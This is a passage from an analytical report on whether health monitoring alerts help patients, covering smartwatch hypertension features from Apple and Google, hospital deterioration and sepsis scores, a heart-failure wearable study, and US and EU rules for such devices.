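The overall figures imply that about 29% of the eligible adults have undiagnosed hypertension. If all 127 million wore the watch, it would correctly alert about 15 million people, miss 22 million and falsely alert 7 million. These numbers illustrate the scale of the problem and are not a forecast, since most of these adults don't own a suitable watch and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

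The differences between age groups are also less certain than they appear in the table. Cohen and colleagues used one sensitivity and one specificity for everyone, but in Apple's study the sensitivity for people under 60 was about 0.69 times that for older people, and the specificity was 1.09 times as high. If about a quarter to a third of the participants were 60 or over, these ratios put sensitivity at roughly 52% and specificity at 86% in the older group. For someone in that group with a 45% chance of high blood pressure, an alert would raise the chance to about 76%, and no alert would lower it to about 31%. These corrections are small, and the lack of an alert is still weak evidence against high blood pressure.

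### Google's study and the clinic reading

A doctor's cuff also misses cases of high blood pressure. A Google study published in *Nature* in November 2026 compared the cuff with smartwatch alerts. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* introduces a system that uses an ordinary smartwatch's optical sensor and its accelerometer, which picks up the body's slight recoil at each heartbeat.

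Google trained a neural network on 492,347 hours of recordings from 2,109 people, according to 虎嗅's *加个AI功能，旧款智能手表就能测血压？* (2026). The network learned to judge which recordings came from the same person. Recognising people inflated the scores in the blood pressure studies, but here it is a sensible way to learn lasting features of someone's circulation, and it can't inflate the result if the final test uses new people. The software averages the network's output over several days and combines it with the wearer's height to calculate a probability of hypertension. Users need to wear the watch eight hours a day, five days a month.

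The final test included 196 people at five US centres who had no history of cardiovascular disease and weren't taking blood pressure drugs (IT之家, *谷歌AI新研究*, 2026). The reference standard was 24-hour monitoring with a cuff that inflates repeatedly. This is stricter than a single clinic reading and, unlike Apple's home readings, includes pressure during sleep.

The watch had a sensitivity of 65.8% and the clinic cuff 55.3%, both with a specificity of 90%. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant (赵, 2026, *智能手表也能检测高血压了*). The percentages imply that 76 of the 196 people had hypertension. The watch flagged 50 of them and the clinic cuff 42, and each wrongly flagged 12 of the other 120. With only 76 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the watch's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 75%.

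IT之家 also reports a test of the watch for confirming hypertension in people whose initial screening was high. The watch's PPV was 96.7%, its sensitivity 78.4% and its specificity 90.9%. These percentages are consistent with a group as small as 48 people, 11 of them without hypertension. In a group that size, one more false alert would lower the specificity to 82%. Several days of home cuff readings found more cases than the watch but also gave more false positives, according to 虎嗅.

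Google's 65.8% looks much better than Apple's 41.2%, but the studies used different reference standards and participants. Hypertension was also more common in Google's group (39% compared with 31%), which may mean that it had more severe cases, and those are easier to detect. Running both watches on the same people would settle it. Taking the results at face value, here is what each test would mean for the person with a 45% chance beforehand:

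| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's notification | 41.2% | 92.3% | 81% | 34% |
| Google's system | 65.8% | 90.0% | 84% | 24% |
| Clinic cuff in Google's study | 55.3% | 90.0% | 82% | 29% |

I was surprised that a normal clinic reading (bottom row) still leaves this person with a 29% chance of hypertension, not far below the 34% when an Apple Watch gives no alert. The 29% estimate comes from one small study, but it fits the guidelines, which recommend confirming hypertension with readings taken both inside and outside the clinic.

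Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, reports that Google released blood pressure trends on the Pixel Watch 3 and later models on September 24, about six weeks before the paper appeared. IT之家 writes that the published research supplies the feature's core technology, whereas 虎嗅 describes the system as not yet in a product.

### The case for alerts and the fear of false reassurance

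Supporters compare the watch with no measurement at all. Apple points out that many people don't see a doctor regularly, and it expects to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year. Ami Bhatt of the American College of Cardiology, who chairs an FDA advisory committee on digital health, argues in Cardiovascular Business' *New Apple Watch Ultra 3 makes early hypertension detection a priority* that one check a year at the doctor's office isn't very sensitive. Bhatt's main concern is that the watch is expensive, so the people who would benefit most may not have one.

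The number of people the watch would find depends heavily on who wears it. *The Apple Watch Catches 41% of Undiagnosed Hypertension*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, estimates that among 60 million wearers the feature could find 3.4 million people with hypertension and send 3.3 million false alerts. Only about half of the alerts would then be correct. The post also cites a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 71%, but that figure came from a study in which hypertension was about twice as common.

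Critics focus on the people who get no alert. Cohen told MedTech Dive that the absence of an alert "provides limited reassurance, particularly in older and higher-risk ...". A 62-year-old whose watch has given no alert for a year might skip the annual blood pressure check that guidelines recommend from the age of 40. The FDA-approved wording states that the absence of a notification doesn't mean the absence of hypertension. Apple's setup screens include a similar warning, but few people remember a setup screen a year later.

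In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, raises a different objection. If 10 million people used the feature and 20% of them had undiagnosed hypertension, about 820,000 people with correct alerts and 640,000 with false ones would compete with sicker patients for appointments. I think this objection is weaker than the one about false reassurance. Apple advises alerted users to measure their pressure with a cuff for seven days before they share the results with a doctor, and many false alerts could end there. But some users won't buy a cuff and will go straight to the doctor.

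Both sides want a cuff reading to confirm the diagnosis. Adam Bress, the senior researcher on the JAMA letter, even calls it "a good thing" if the alerts bring people into care. The two sides mostly disagree about how people behave after an alert or a long period without one, which researchers could measure.

The feature finds about 41 of every 100 people with undiagnosed hypertension and misses 59. Suppose 30% of those it finds, about 12 people, get a diagnosis they would not otherwise have had. That gain would disappear if about 21% of those it misses, also about 12 people, went without a diagnosis they would otherwise have had. In general, the benefit disappears if the share of missed people who lose a diagnosis reaches 70% of the share of alerted people who gain one (41.2 / 58.8). This counts every diagnosis equally, which slightly understates the benefit because the feature is better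 at finding stage 2 hypertension.

Researchers would need to follow both alerted and unalerted users. For alerted users, they would record how many check their pressure with a cuff, get a diagnosis and start treatment. For unalerted users, they would record whether routine checks become less frequent. The JAMA team's planned studies would estimate how many Americans get false alerts or no alert by region, income and education. Those estimates will help show who is affected, but not how those people respond.

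Researchers could randomly switch the feature on for half of a group of new watch owners and leave it off for the rest. This would be better than comparing alerted with unalerted users, because the alerted group has higher blood pressure and would get more diagnoses anyway. If 5% of people without the feature and 7% of those with it got a new diagnosis within a year, a trial with about 2,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The total of about 4,400 people is roughly twice as many as Apple enrolled in its validation study. The researchers should also measure everyone's blood pressure with a cuff at the end, since a count of diagnoses would leave out people whose hypertension neither the watch nor a doctor had found.

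## Hospital deterioration scores: whether alerts change outcomes

A trial of hypertension alerts would have to follow people after the alert. Hospital researchers have done this for years, usually by counting deaths. Many of the alerts they study come from early warning scores, which estimate how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to deteriorate, meaning to suddenly get worse and need intensive care.

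### What has to happen after an alert

A correct alert helps only if it comes early enough for treatment to make a difference. Someone then has to see it, believe it and act on it, and the action has to work.

Suppose 100 ward patients deteriorate in a month. The score flags 60 of them in time, staff notice 80% of those alerts and act on three quarters of the ones they notice, and acting prevents one death in ten cases:

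$$60 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 = 3.6 \text{ deaths prevented}$$

A better model that flagged 75 patients in time would prevent 4.5 deaths, while keeping the old model and getting staff to act on every alert they notice would prevent 4.8. These figures are too high if staff would have acted without an alert. For example, if they already knew about half of the patients, the benefit would halve.

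### Six scores at Yale

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Patients deteriorated in 4.6% of stays, with deterioration defined as transfer from the ward to intensive care or death on the ward. Three scores are simple point systems based mostly on vital signs: the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and its revision, NEWS2. The other three are commercial: the Rothman Index, Epic's Deterioration Index and eCART, a machine learning model.

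Except for the AUROC, the figures below are for a high-risk threshold, which the researchers chose so that every score had about the same specificity as a NEWS of 7 (roughly 98.5%).

| Score | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations flagged | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
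| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

NEWS and the Rothman Index have almost the same AUROC, but the median lead time is eight hours for NEWS and zero for the Rothman Index. The Rothman Index's median is zero because it flagged fewer than half of all deteriorations, and Edelson and colleagues counted every deterioration that a score never flagged as a lead time of zero. When it did flag a deterioration, it often did so early. Its lead time was 42 hours or more for a quarter of all deteriorations, or about half of those it flagged.

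About 1.9% of Rothman Index scores and 1.8% of NEWS scores were past the threshold, but those Rothman scores came from 29,036 stays and those NEWS scores from 51,491. The Rothman Index must therefore have flagged the same patients repeatedly. The AUROC doesn't reflect this repetition because the researchers calculated it from one randomly chosen score per stay.

The longest lead times also deserve some suspicion. Lead time was measured from a patient's first high score, however early in the stay that was, and a quarter of deteriorations had a NEWS lead time of at least 63 hours. For PPV, an alert counted as correct only if the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. The same alert could therefore count as a false alarm in the PPV results and as nearly three days of warning in the lead-time results.

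At a lower threshold, every score had a median lead time of at least 20 hours but flagged between 20% and 36% of all stays. It is hard to say how much warning is enough, but Edelson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration.

eCART's lead is large, but Edelson holds shares in AgileMD, a company linked to the product, and both Edelson and Churpek have patent interests in it. The comparison also wasn't quite like for like. The researchers calculated eCART afterwards from stored records, while the Rothman Index and Epic's index ran live and staff could see them. In four of the seven hospitals, nurses on the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient gets worse) received alerts on their phones. If such an alert led them to prevent a transfer to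 intensive care, the study would have counted it as false. The results were similar in hospitals with and without phone alerts, so this probably didn't matter much.

The study didn't measure whether staff already knew that the flagged patients were getting worse, or whether any patient was better off.

### Fewer deaths at 11 New Jersey hospitals

Epic's Deterioration Index had the lowest AUROC of the three commercial scores at Yale, but it has one of the most encouraging results on deaths. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, announced in July that the death rate among high-risk patients had fallen from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced alerts based on the index. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the study in NEJM AI. It compares 23,132 high-risk patients treated at 11 hospitals before or after the alerts began.

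*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a protocol based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which uses 31 variables and updates every 15 minutes. When a patient's score passes 60, the system sends an alert straight to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The hospitals also trained their staff. The share of high-risk stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

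The 18% reduction in the odds of death is the figure to use because it adjusts for differences in risk between the two groups. The raw percentages imply a 24% reduction in the odds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients. The adjusted reduction would lower the original death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or roughly one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

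The fall in deaths seems too large for extra visits alone to explain. The team saw an additional 12.2 of every 100 high-risk patients, and about 3.3 fewer of every 100 died. If the extra visits alone explained this, they would have saved 27 of every 100 additional patients seen. But only about 23 in 100 high-risk patients died before the alerts began, so the extra patients would have to have been much sicker than average, and the visits would have to have saved nearly everyone they could. Some of the improvement could have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, better care on the wards after the training, or a general decline in deaths over the same years.

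The way the study selected patients could also have affected its result. It counted patients whose score passed 60, and the score depends on what staff record. If nurses checked vital signs more often after the rollout, more patients with a brief bad spell would have passed 60. These milder cases would lower the death rate in the high-risk group without saving anyone. Deaths among all admitted patients would be a more reliable measure. Deaths within 30 days would be better still, because a visit from the team may lead a dying patient to choose a hospice, and a count of hospital deaths would miss that death.

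The score and the response teams were introduced together, so this design can't separate their effects. RWJBarnabas doesn't claim otherwise. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, says the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists training and general awareness among the likely causes. Pennic writes that the study "proved" that early bedside visits can reverse deterioration, but a comparison of this kind can't prove that.

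To isolate the score's effect, the system could give every hospital the same teams and training, then randomly assign each to call the team using either Epic's index or NEWS. The Yale results suggest that NEWS would perform about as well as Epic's index. At Yale, Epic's index flagged 54% of deteriorations at a threshold of 54 and 30% at 65, so a threshold of 60 would miss around half or more.

### Two stronger designs

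*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested the same index at Stanford with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 66 is about as sick as one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert. A jump in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert and the response to it. General improvements in care would affect both groups, so they can't explain the jump.

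Among 9,938 patients at Stanford, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. This is good evidence that the alert changed what staff did, though only for patients near the alert threshold. It is weaker evidence that patients' health improved, because staff decide when to call the team, and a nurse may not need to call it if the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside. Fewer calls counted as a success at Stanford, whereas the alerts in New Jersey were supposed to work by prompting more of them.

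Random assignment gives stronger evidence still. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use a warning score or continue usual care. The score applied machine learning to nursing notes instead of vital signs and laboratory results, on the idea that nurses check and write about a patient more often when something worries them. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

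The 42% relative reduction is surprisingly large for an alert. The trial randomised units, so some of the reduction may come from differences between them that happened to favour the score. An effect half that size would still be worth having. The trial also suggests that a score can help by passing on a nurse's concern to the rest of the team, even if the nurse already knew that the patient was in trouble.

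### What sepsis alerts did for patients

An alert adds little if simple bedside scores have already flagged the patient, and version 1 of Epic's sepsis model tended to alert later than such scores. Other sepsis alerts have done better, but reviewers disagree about how much better.

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 22 studies of 19,580 emergency patients. In the 18 studies that counted deaths, the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). One table gives the risk ratio as 0.71, which doesn't fit the interval and looks like a misprint. Patients also got antibiotics and fluids sooner with alerts.

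Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial. Many of the others compared patients from before and after a hospital introduced alerts, which can make alerts look more effective than they are. Suppose staff recognise 100 sepsis patients a year and 14 die, the average death rate in these studies. With alerts, they recognise the same 100 plus 25 patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 14% to 11.2%, a 20% reduction that nearly matches the pooled result, although 14 patients still die.

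Ten of the 22 systems weren't electronic and relied on, for example, a staff member announcing a suspected case. The risk ratio was 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for the rest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the software may have made no difference.

*Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition*, a cautious review from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), concludes that recent studies don't support the claim that these programmes reduce deaths, shorten stays or improve care in adults. The reviewers considered only studies with a US site. They based their findings on seven earlier reviews and eight studies with stronger designs, and set aside 36 simple before-and-after studies. Much of Kim and colleagues' evidence is of the kind that AHRQ left out.

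Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) pooled only randomised trials in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*. The seven trials included 3,409 patients with sepsis, and the odds ratio for death was 0.84 (interval 0.60 to 1.18).

The reviews' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. At a death rate of 14%, an odds ratio of 0.84 means about 14% fewer deaths, not far from Kim and colleagues' 19%. They differ in certainty. The trials were too small to rule out either a large benefit or a modest harm. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 14% to 12% would require about 8,900 patients, more than twice as many as the seven trials had.

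In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients with alerts got them only about five minutes (0.08 hours) sooner on average. If alerts save lives mainly by speeding up treatment, a difference this small is unlikely to save many lives.

All three reviews had finished searching before the largest trial appeared. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues found fewer in-hospital deaths within 90 days when wards in Saudi Arabia used an electronic sepsis alert. Patients with an alert were also more likely to get a lactate test and fluids. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 45 wards and 60,000 adults. The wards switched the alert on at different, randomly chosen times, so the researchers could compare wards that had it with wards that did not have it yet. This comparison was important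 because the trial ran from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic was changing death rates from month to month.

The alert used qSOFA, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. When a patient had two of the three, a message went to both the nurse and the doctor, who had to acknowledge it and write down what they found. The researchers had trained them in what to do next.

Epic's sepsis model also has a favourable outcome study, but a less convincing one. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* followed one health system for the first four months after clinicians could see the model's output. In-hospital mortality was 1.21%, compared with 1.82% predicted by a statistical model built on earlier patients. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with a predicted 47.0%.

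Fewer deaths with fewer antibiotics could mean that doctors aimed their treatment better, or that the later patients were healthier in ways the statistical model missed. In the unadjusted figures, sepsis was less common after the launch. The earlier period included a whole winter, while the later one ran from late August to 26 December and missed most of the next winter. Comparing the later period with the same months a year earlier would be a simple check.

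### Heart failure at home

People with heart failure, whose hearts pump too little blood for the body's needs, often get worse gradually between clinic visits. A watch might detect the decline before they need urgent care. UHN (2026), a Toronto hospital network, reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which 217 patients wore an Apple Watch for three months during daily life.

The researchers trained a model to estimate peak oxygen uptake, the most oxygen the body can use in hard exercise, from signals such as heart rate and activity. They trained it on 154 patients and validated it on the other 63, according to UHN's *Smartwatches for Heart Health*. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory exercise tests. Each 10% drop in a person's estimate was associated with a 3.62 times higher risk of unplanned care, which typically followed about a week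 after the drop first appeared.

A modified version of the model then showed a similar link in 193 Americans with heart failure who wore a Fitbit, this time with about three weeks' warning. The link held up in different people with a different device, a strength that many of the wearables in earlier sections lack. However, the outcome included unscheduled clinic visits and treatment with furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, through a drip, as well as hospital admissions.

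A risk ratio of 3.62 doesn't show how well an alert would work. If a stable patient had a 2% chance of needing unplanned care in a given week (an invented figure), a 10% drop would raise it to about 7%. If a clinic phoned every patient with such a drop, about 93 of every 100 calls would go to people who wouldn't have needed unplanned care that week. The calls may still be worthwhile, since a call costs much less than an admission. To decide, a clinic needs to know how often stable patients have a 10% drop and how many of the people who end up in hospital had one.

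The correlation of 0.85 may mostly reflect differences between people, as with the blood pressure models, whereas the alert would depend on changes within one person. The primary analysis also excluded people who wore the watch for fewer than ten of the 90 days, and some patients may stop wearing it because they feel ill.

Most importantly, nobody in the smartwatch study acted on the readings, so it can't show whether a call to the clinic a week earlier would keep anyone out of hospital. Patients who feel breathless walk less, so the model may be detecting something they have already noticed. A randomised trial could test whether alerts help by telling clinics about drops in the estimates for half the patients and withholding them for the other half. The researchers want more validation and a way to fit the system into ordinary care, according to ICT&health's *Smartwatch predicts heart failure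 hospitalizations* (2026). Apple supplied 200 phones and watches, helped build the study's app and commented on the manuscript, and the researchers are looking into a patent.

### Is high accuracy enough, and is it necessary?

High accuracy alone is not enough, because an alert has no effect if nobody responds to it. When the NightWatch seizure alarm correctly detected a seizure, caregivers did not come promptly about a third of the time, and parents' stress fell only slightly.

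There is little direct hospital evidence on whether accurate alerts can fail to improve outcomes. To show that they can, researchers would have to take a score that performed well on their own patients, randomise its use and find no benefit. The disappointing sepsis trials don't quite do this, because their alerts may not have been accurate. AHRQ's reviewers could not compare the alerts' PPVs because the patients and methods varied too much. Edelson and colleagues cite a study in which an earlier version of eCART was associated with fewer deaths, earlier transfers to intensive care and more frequent checks of vital signs. These results are consistent with accurate alerts leading to action, but the study wasn't a randomised trial.

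The evidence is stronger against the second claim, that high accuracy is necessary. The Saudi wards had fewer deaths with a three-item check that needs no machine learning. The New Jersey hospitals reported fewer deaths with an index that performed worse than a hand-calculated score at Yale. In both places, the alert went to named, trained people who knew what to do next. Other changes could explain some or all of the New Jersey result, so the Saudi trial is the stronger evidence.

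Some accuracy is necessary, or the alerts would send staff to patients at random. Beyond that, better accuracy means a larger share of visits go to patients who are deteriorating. At the high-risk threshold at Yale, eCART flagged 23% more patients than Epic's index but caught 42% more deteriorations. A hospital whose response team already answers alerts could gain a lot from that difference, while one where alerts sit unread on a desktop screen would do better to fix that first.

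## What regulators require, and the dispute over how much to test first

In the United States, a company can usually sell a monitoring system without showing that it prevents deaths or improves care. How much the company has to show depends on the product's legal route, which depends largely on what the company says the product is for.

### Clearance by similarity

NightWatch+ US and Apple's hypertension feature both reached the market through 510(k) clearance. For this, the company has to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and no technical differences that make it less safe or effective. A company can use the De Novo route for a new kind of device that carries low or moderate risk and has no existing device to compare with. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires much stronger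 clinical evidence.

No general rule requires a company seeking clearance to collect data prospectively or in patients' homes. The FDA asks for clinical data when laboratory comparisons aren't enough to determine whether two devices are equivalent. It judges each application separately, so the evidence varies a lot. LivAssured supplied a home trial, Apple had people wear the watch in daily life for 30 days, and Empatica tested its wristband in hospitals.

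Clearance also covers only the use that the FDA reviewed. RAPS's *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints* reports that FDA officials warned drug companies not to treat a wearable's clearance as proof that its measurements can serve as a trial's outcome. The officials wanted companies to validate the measurement in the type of patient the trial will enrol and to decide in advance how to handle missing data. A hospital that wants to use a cleared device on a different group of patients could sensibly ask for the same two things.

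### The wellness exemption

The FDA doesn't review low-risk products that only promote general health, such as step counters. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued on January 6, extends this to some wearables that estimate blood pressure with a light sensor. A wristband may show blood pressure next to sleep and pulse if the company presents it as information about activity and recovery. It may also tell the wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful. But it can't name a disease, call a reading abnormal, claim clinical accuracy or guide treatment.

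Six months earlier, the agency had sent a warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP over its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. According to the National Law Review, the FDA objected to statements about daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights. The law firm Blank Rome, in *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, interprets the new policy as a step back from that letter. That seems right about the feature itself, although a "medical grade" claim would still exclude a product from the policy.

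If the displayed values look like the ones doctors use, the company must have validated them, either through its own testing or with peer-reviewed literature. The FDA's policy sets no limit on the error and doesn't require a test on new people or in daily life. A company could therefore meet the condition in good faith by testing its model on the same people whose data it used for training, as some published studies have done. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion in the policy doesn't establish that it is safe or effective.

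The exemption depends on what the manufacturer claims, not on how hard the measurement is. Estimating blood pressure in mm Hg from the wrist is harder than deciding once every 30 days whether someone may have hypertension. Yet the wristband can go on sale without review, while Apple needed clearance because its alert names the disease. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the updated policy covers wearables but does not specifically address AI.

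### Software that advises clinicians

Software that gives advice to doctors and nurses is not a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in its current version of January 29, explains how the agency reads them:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
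- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

Most monitoring systems fail at least one of these. A seizure alarm for parents fails because parents aren't health professionals, and software for urgent decisions fails because nobody has time to check its reasoning. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, software that checks hourly oxygen and pulse readings for deterioration, and software that predicts heart failure admissions from wearable data. These descriptions closely match several systems in earlier sections, though the guidance names no products and isn't legally binding.

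The FDA made two changes in January 2026 that are relevant to monitoring. It wrote that vital signs taken at separate visits don't usually count as a "pattern", which FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes as more of a clarification than a real change. More importantly, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

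Whether the FDA regulates a program can depend on how far ahead it predicts. The agency would not regulate a program that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart problems, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. A deterioration score built from vital signs that nurses record a few times a day might therefore meet the condition about signals and still count as a device, because staff have to act on it within hours.

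The FDA recommends that even unregulated software come with a description for users of the data behind it, the results of any validation and any missing inputs. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The agency counts it as a medical device, partly because doctors can't find out how independent the development and validation data were. A product can therefore come under regulation if its developer doesn't disclose possible data leakage.

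### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

The FDA still has no final general guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. It published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in January 2025, and the draft's page is still marked "Not for implementation". The draft covers the documents a marketing application should include, and the design, deployment and maintenance of the software. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

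FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. It covers plans, like the one for Apple's hypertension feature, in which a company and the agency agree in advance on certain future changes to a product. Such plans also matter for hospital software, because local tuning changes the model.

The rules may change again. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, before and after sale. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released a draft bill that would give the agency new powers over AI.

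### TEMPO: use first, authorisation later

A pilot programme called TEMPO lets selected companies supply devices to patients before the FDA has authorised them for that use. Companies have been able to apply since January 2, 2026. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency expects to take about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic risk (including hypertension); established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. Sepsis, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease are not on the list.

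The device must be used under a clinician's supervision and within ACCESS, a Medicare model that pays providers for managing chronic conditions. Devices with a potential for serious risk can't take part. The FDA may agree not to enforce the authorisation requirement, and possibly the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the company collects data on real patients, reports problems at intervals such as every six months, and is expected to use the results to apply for authorisation.

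The FDA also asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, which the NightWatch home trial largely lacked. The FDA's list doesn't include a comparison group, a serious gap for a condition like hypertension. High readings, like frequent seizures, often ease on their own, which could make a useless device look effective. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Staying on TEMPO* that the agency hasn't specified how much evidence a company needs to get in.

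On July 22, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom. Dexcom's programme is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and to guide changes in behaviour.

| US route | Evidence before use | Evidence after use |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Equivalence to an existing device; clinical data case by case | Reports of serious injuries and malfunctions |
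| Wellness exemption | Validated values if they resemble clinical ones; the company's own tests can suffice | None that the FDA intends to enforce |
| Decision support outside device law | None to the FDA; an explanation for clinicians | None to the FDA |
| TEMPO | Safety data and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Data from real patients, then an application for authorisation |

TEMPO is the only one of these routes that always calls for data from everyday use, collected after patients have started using the device.

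### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software that monitors the body's processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it watches vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. In both classes, an independent organisation designated by a government, called a notified body, must assess the product before sale. Some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

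The manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device works under the normal conditions of its intended use. For a seizure alarm, that means a bedroom at night, so this rule comes closer to requiring home data than anything in the American clearance rules. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a home trial, and a manufacturer may rely on data from an equivalent device if it has enough access to them. The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data after the sale and report on safety regularly.

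The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body. The maker must manage risks, use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, keep logs, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Hospitals that use the system must follow the instructions and monitor how it works. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2, 2028.

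Local tuning is awkward under both US and EU rules. Hellmeier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither explicitly forbids it, but that both expect validation comparable to the original one. They wanted the EU in particular to clarify when an update counts as a "significant change".

### Authorised devices without published validation, and recalls

Authorisation is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone has tested a device. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, looked at 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use existing data. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorisations. They found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%), and only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial.

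Both counts depend on what companies made public, so the FDA may have seen unpublished tests for some of the 226 devices, but hospitals can't use those tests when choosing a product. In addition, most authorised AI devices read medical images rather than monitor patients.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (about 6%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About four in ten recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

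That fits the idea that more testing would have caught problems earlier, but recalls are a weak measure of quality because a company recalls a device only after someone notices a fault. People quickly notice when a monitor crashes, but one that silently misses a third of seizures may stay on sale for years. We therefore can't conclude that the 94% of devices without a recall work.

### What the guidelines ask researchers to report

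Three guidelines are meant to make published tests easier to judge. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It covers where the data came from, how researchers handled missing values, how they separated training data from test data, and how the model performed. Readers can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to their own patients, based on the participants, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. DECIDE-AI is for small early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. It covers errors, safety and how people worked with the system.

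These guidelines would have exposed several of the problems in earlier sections, such as recordings from one person in both the training and test sets. They don't require researchers to run better studies, though, and a paper can fully report a bad design. Hellmeier and colleagues add that existing guidelines include little about keeping a system accurate after a hospital installs it.

### Large independent studies before use

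Some researchers and clinicians want large independent tests on several groups of patients before anyone relies on a monitoring system. They argue first that developers' own figures are too optimistic, and the results of the seizure detection challenge strongly support this.

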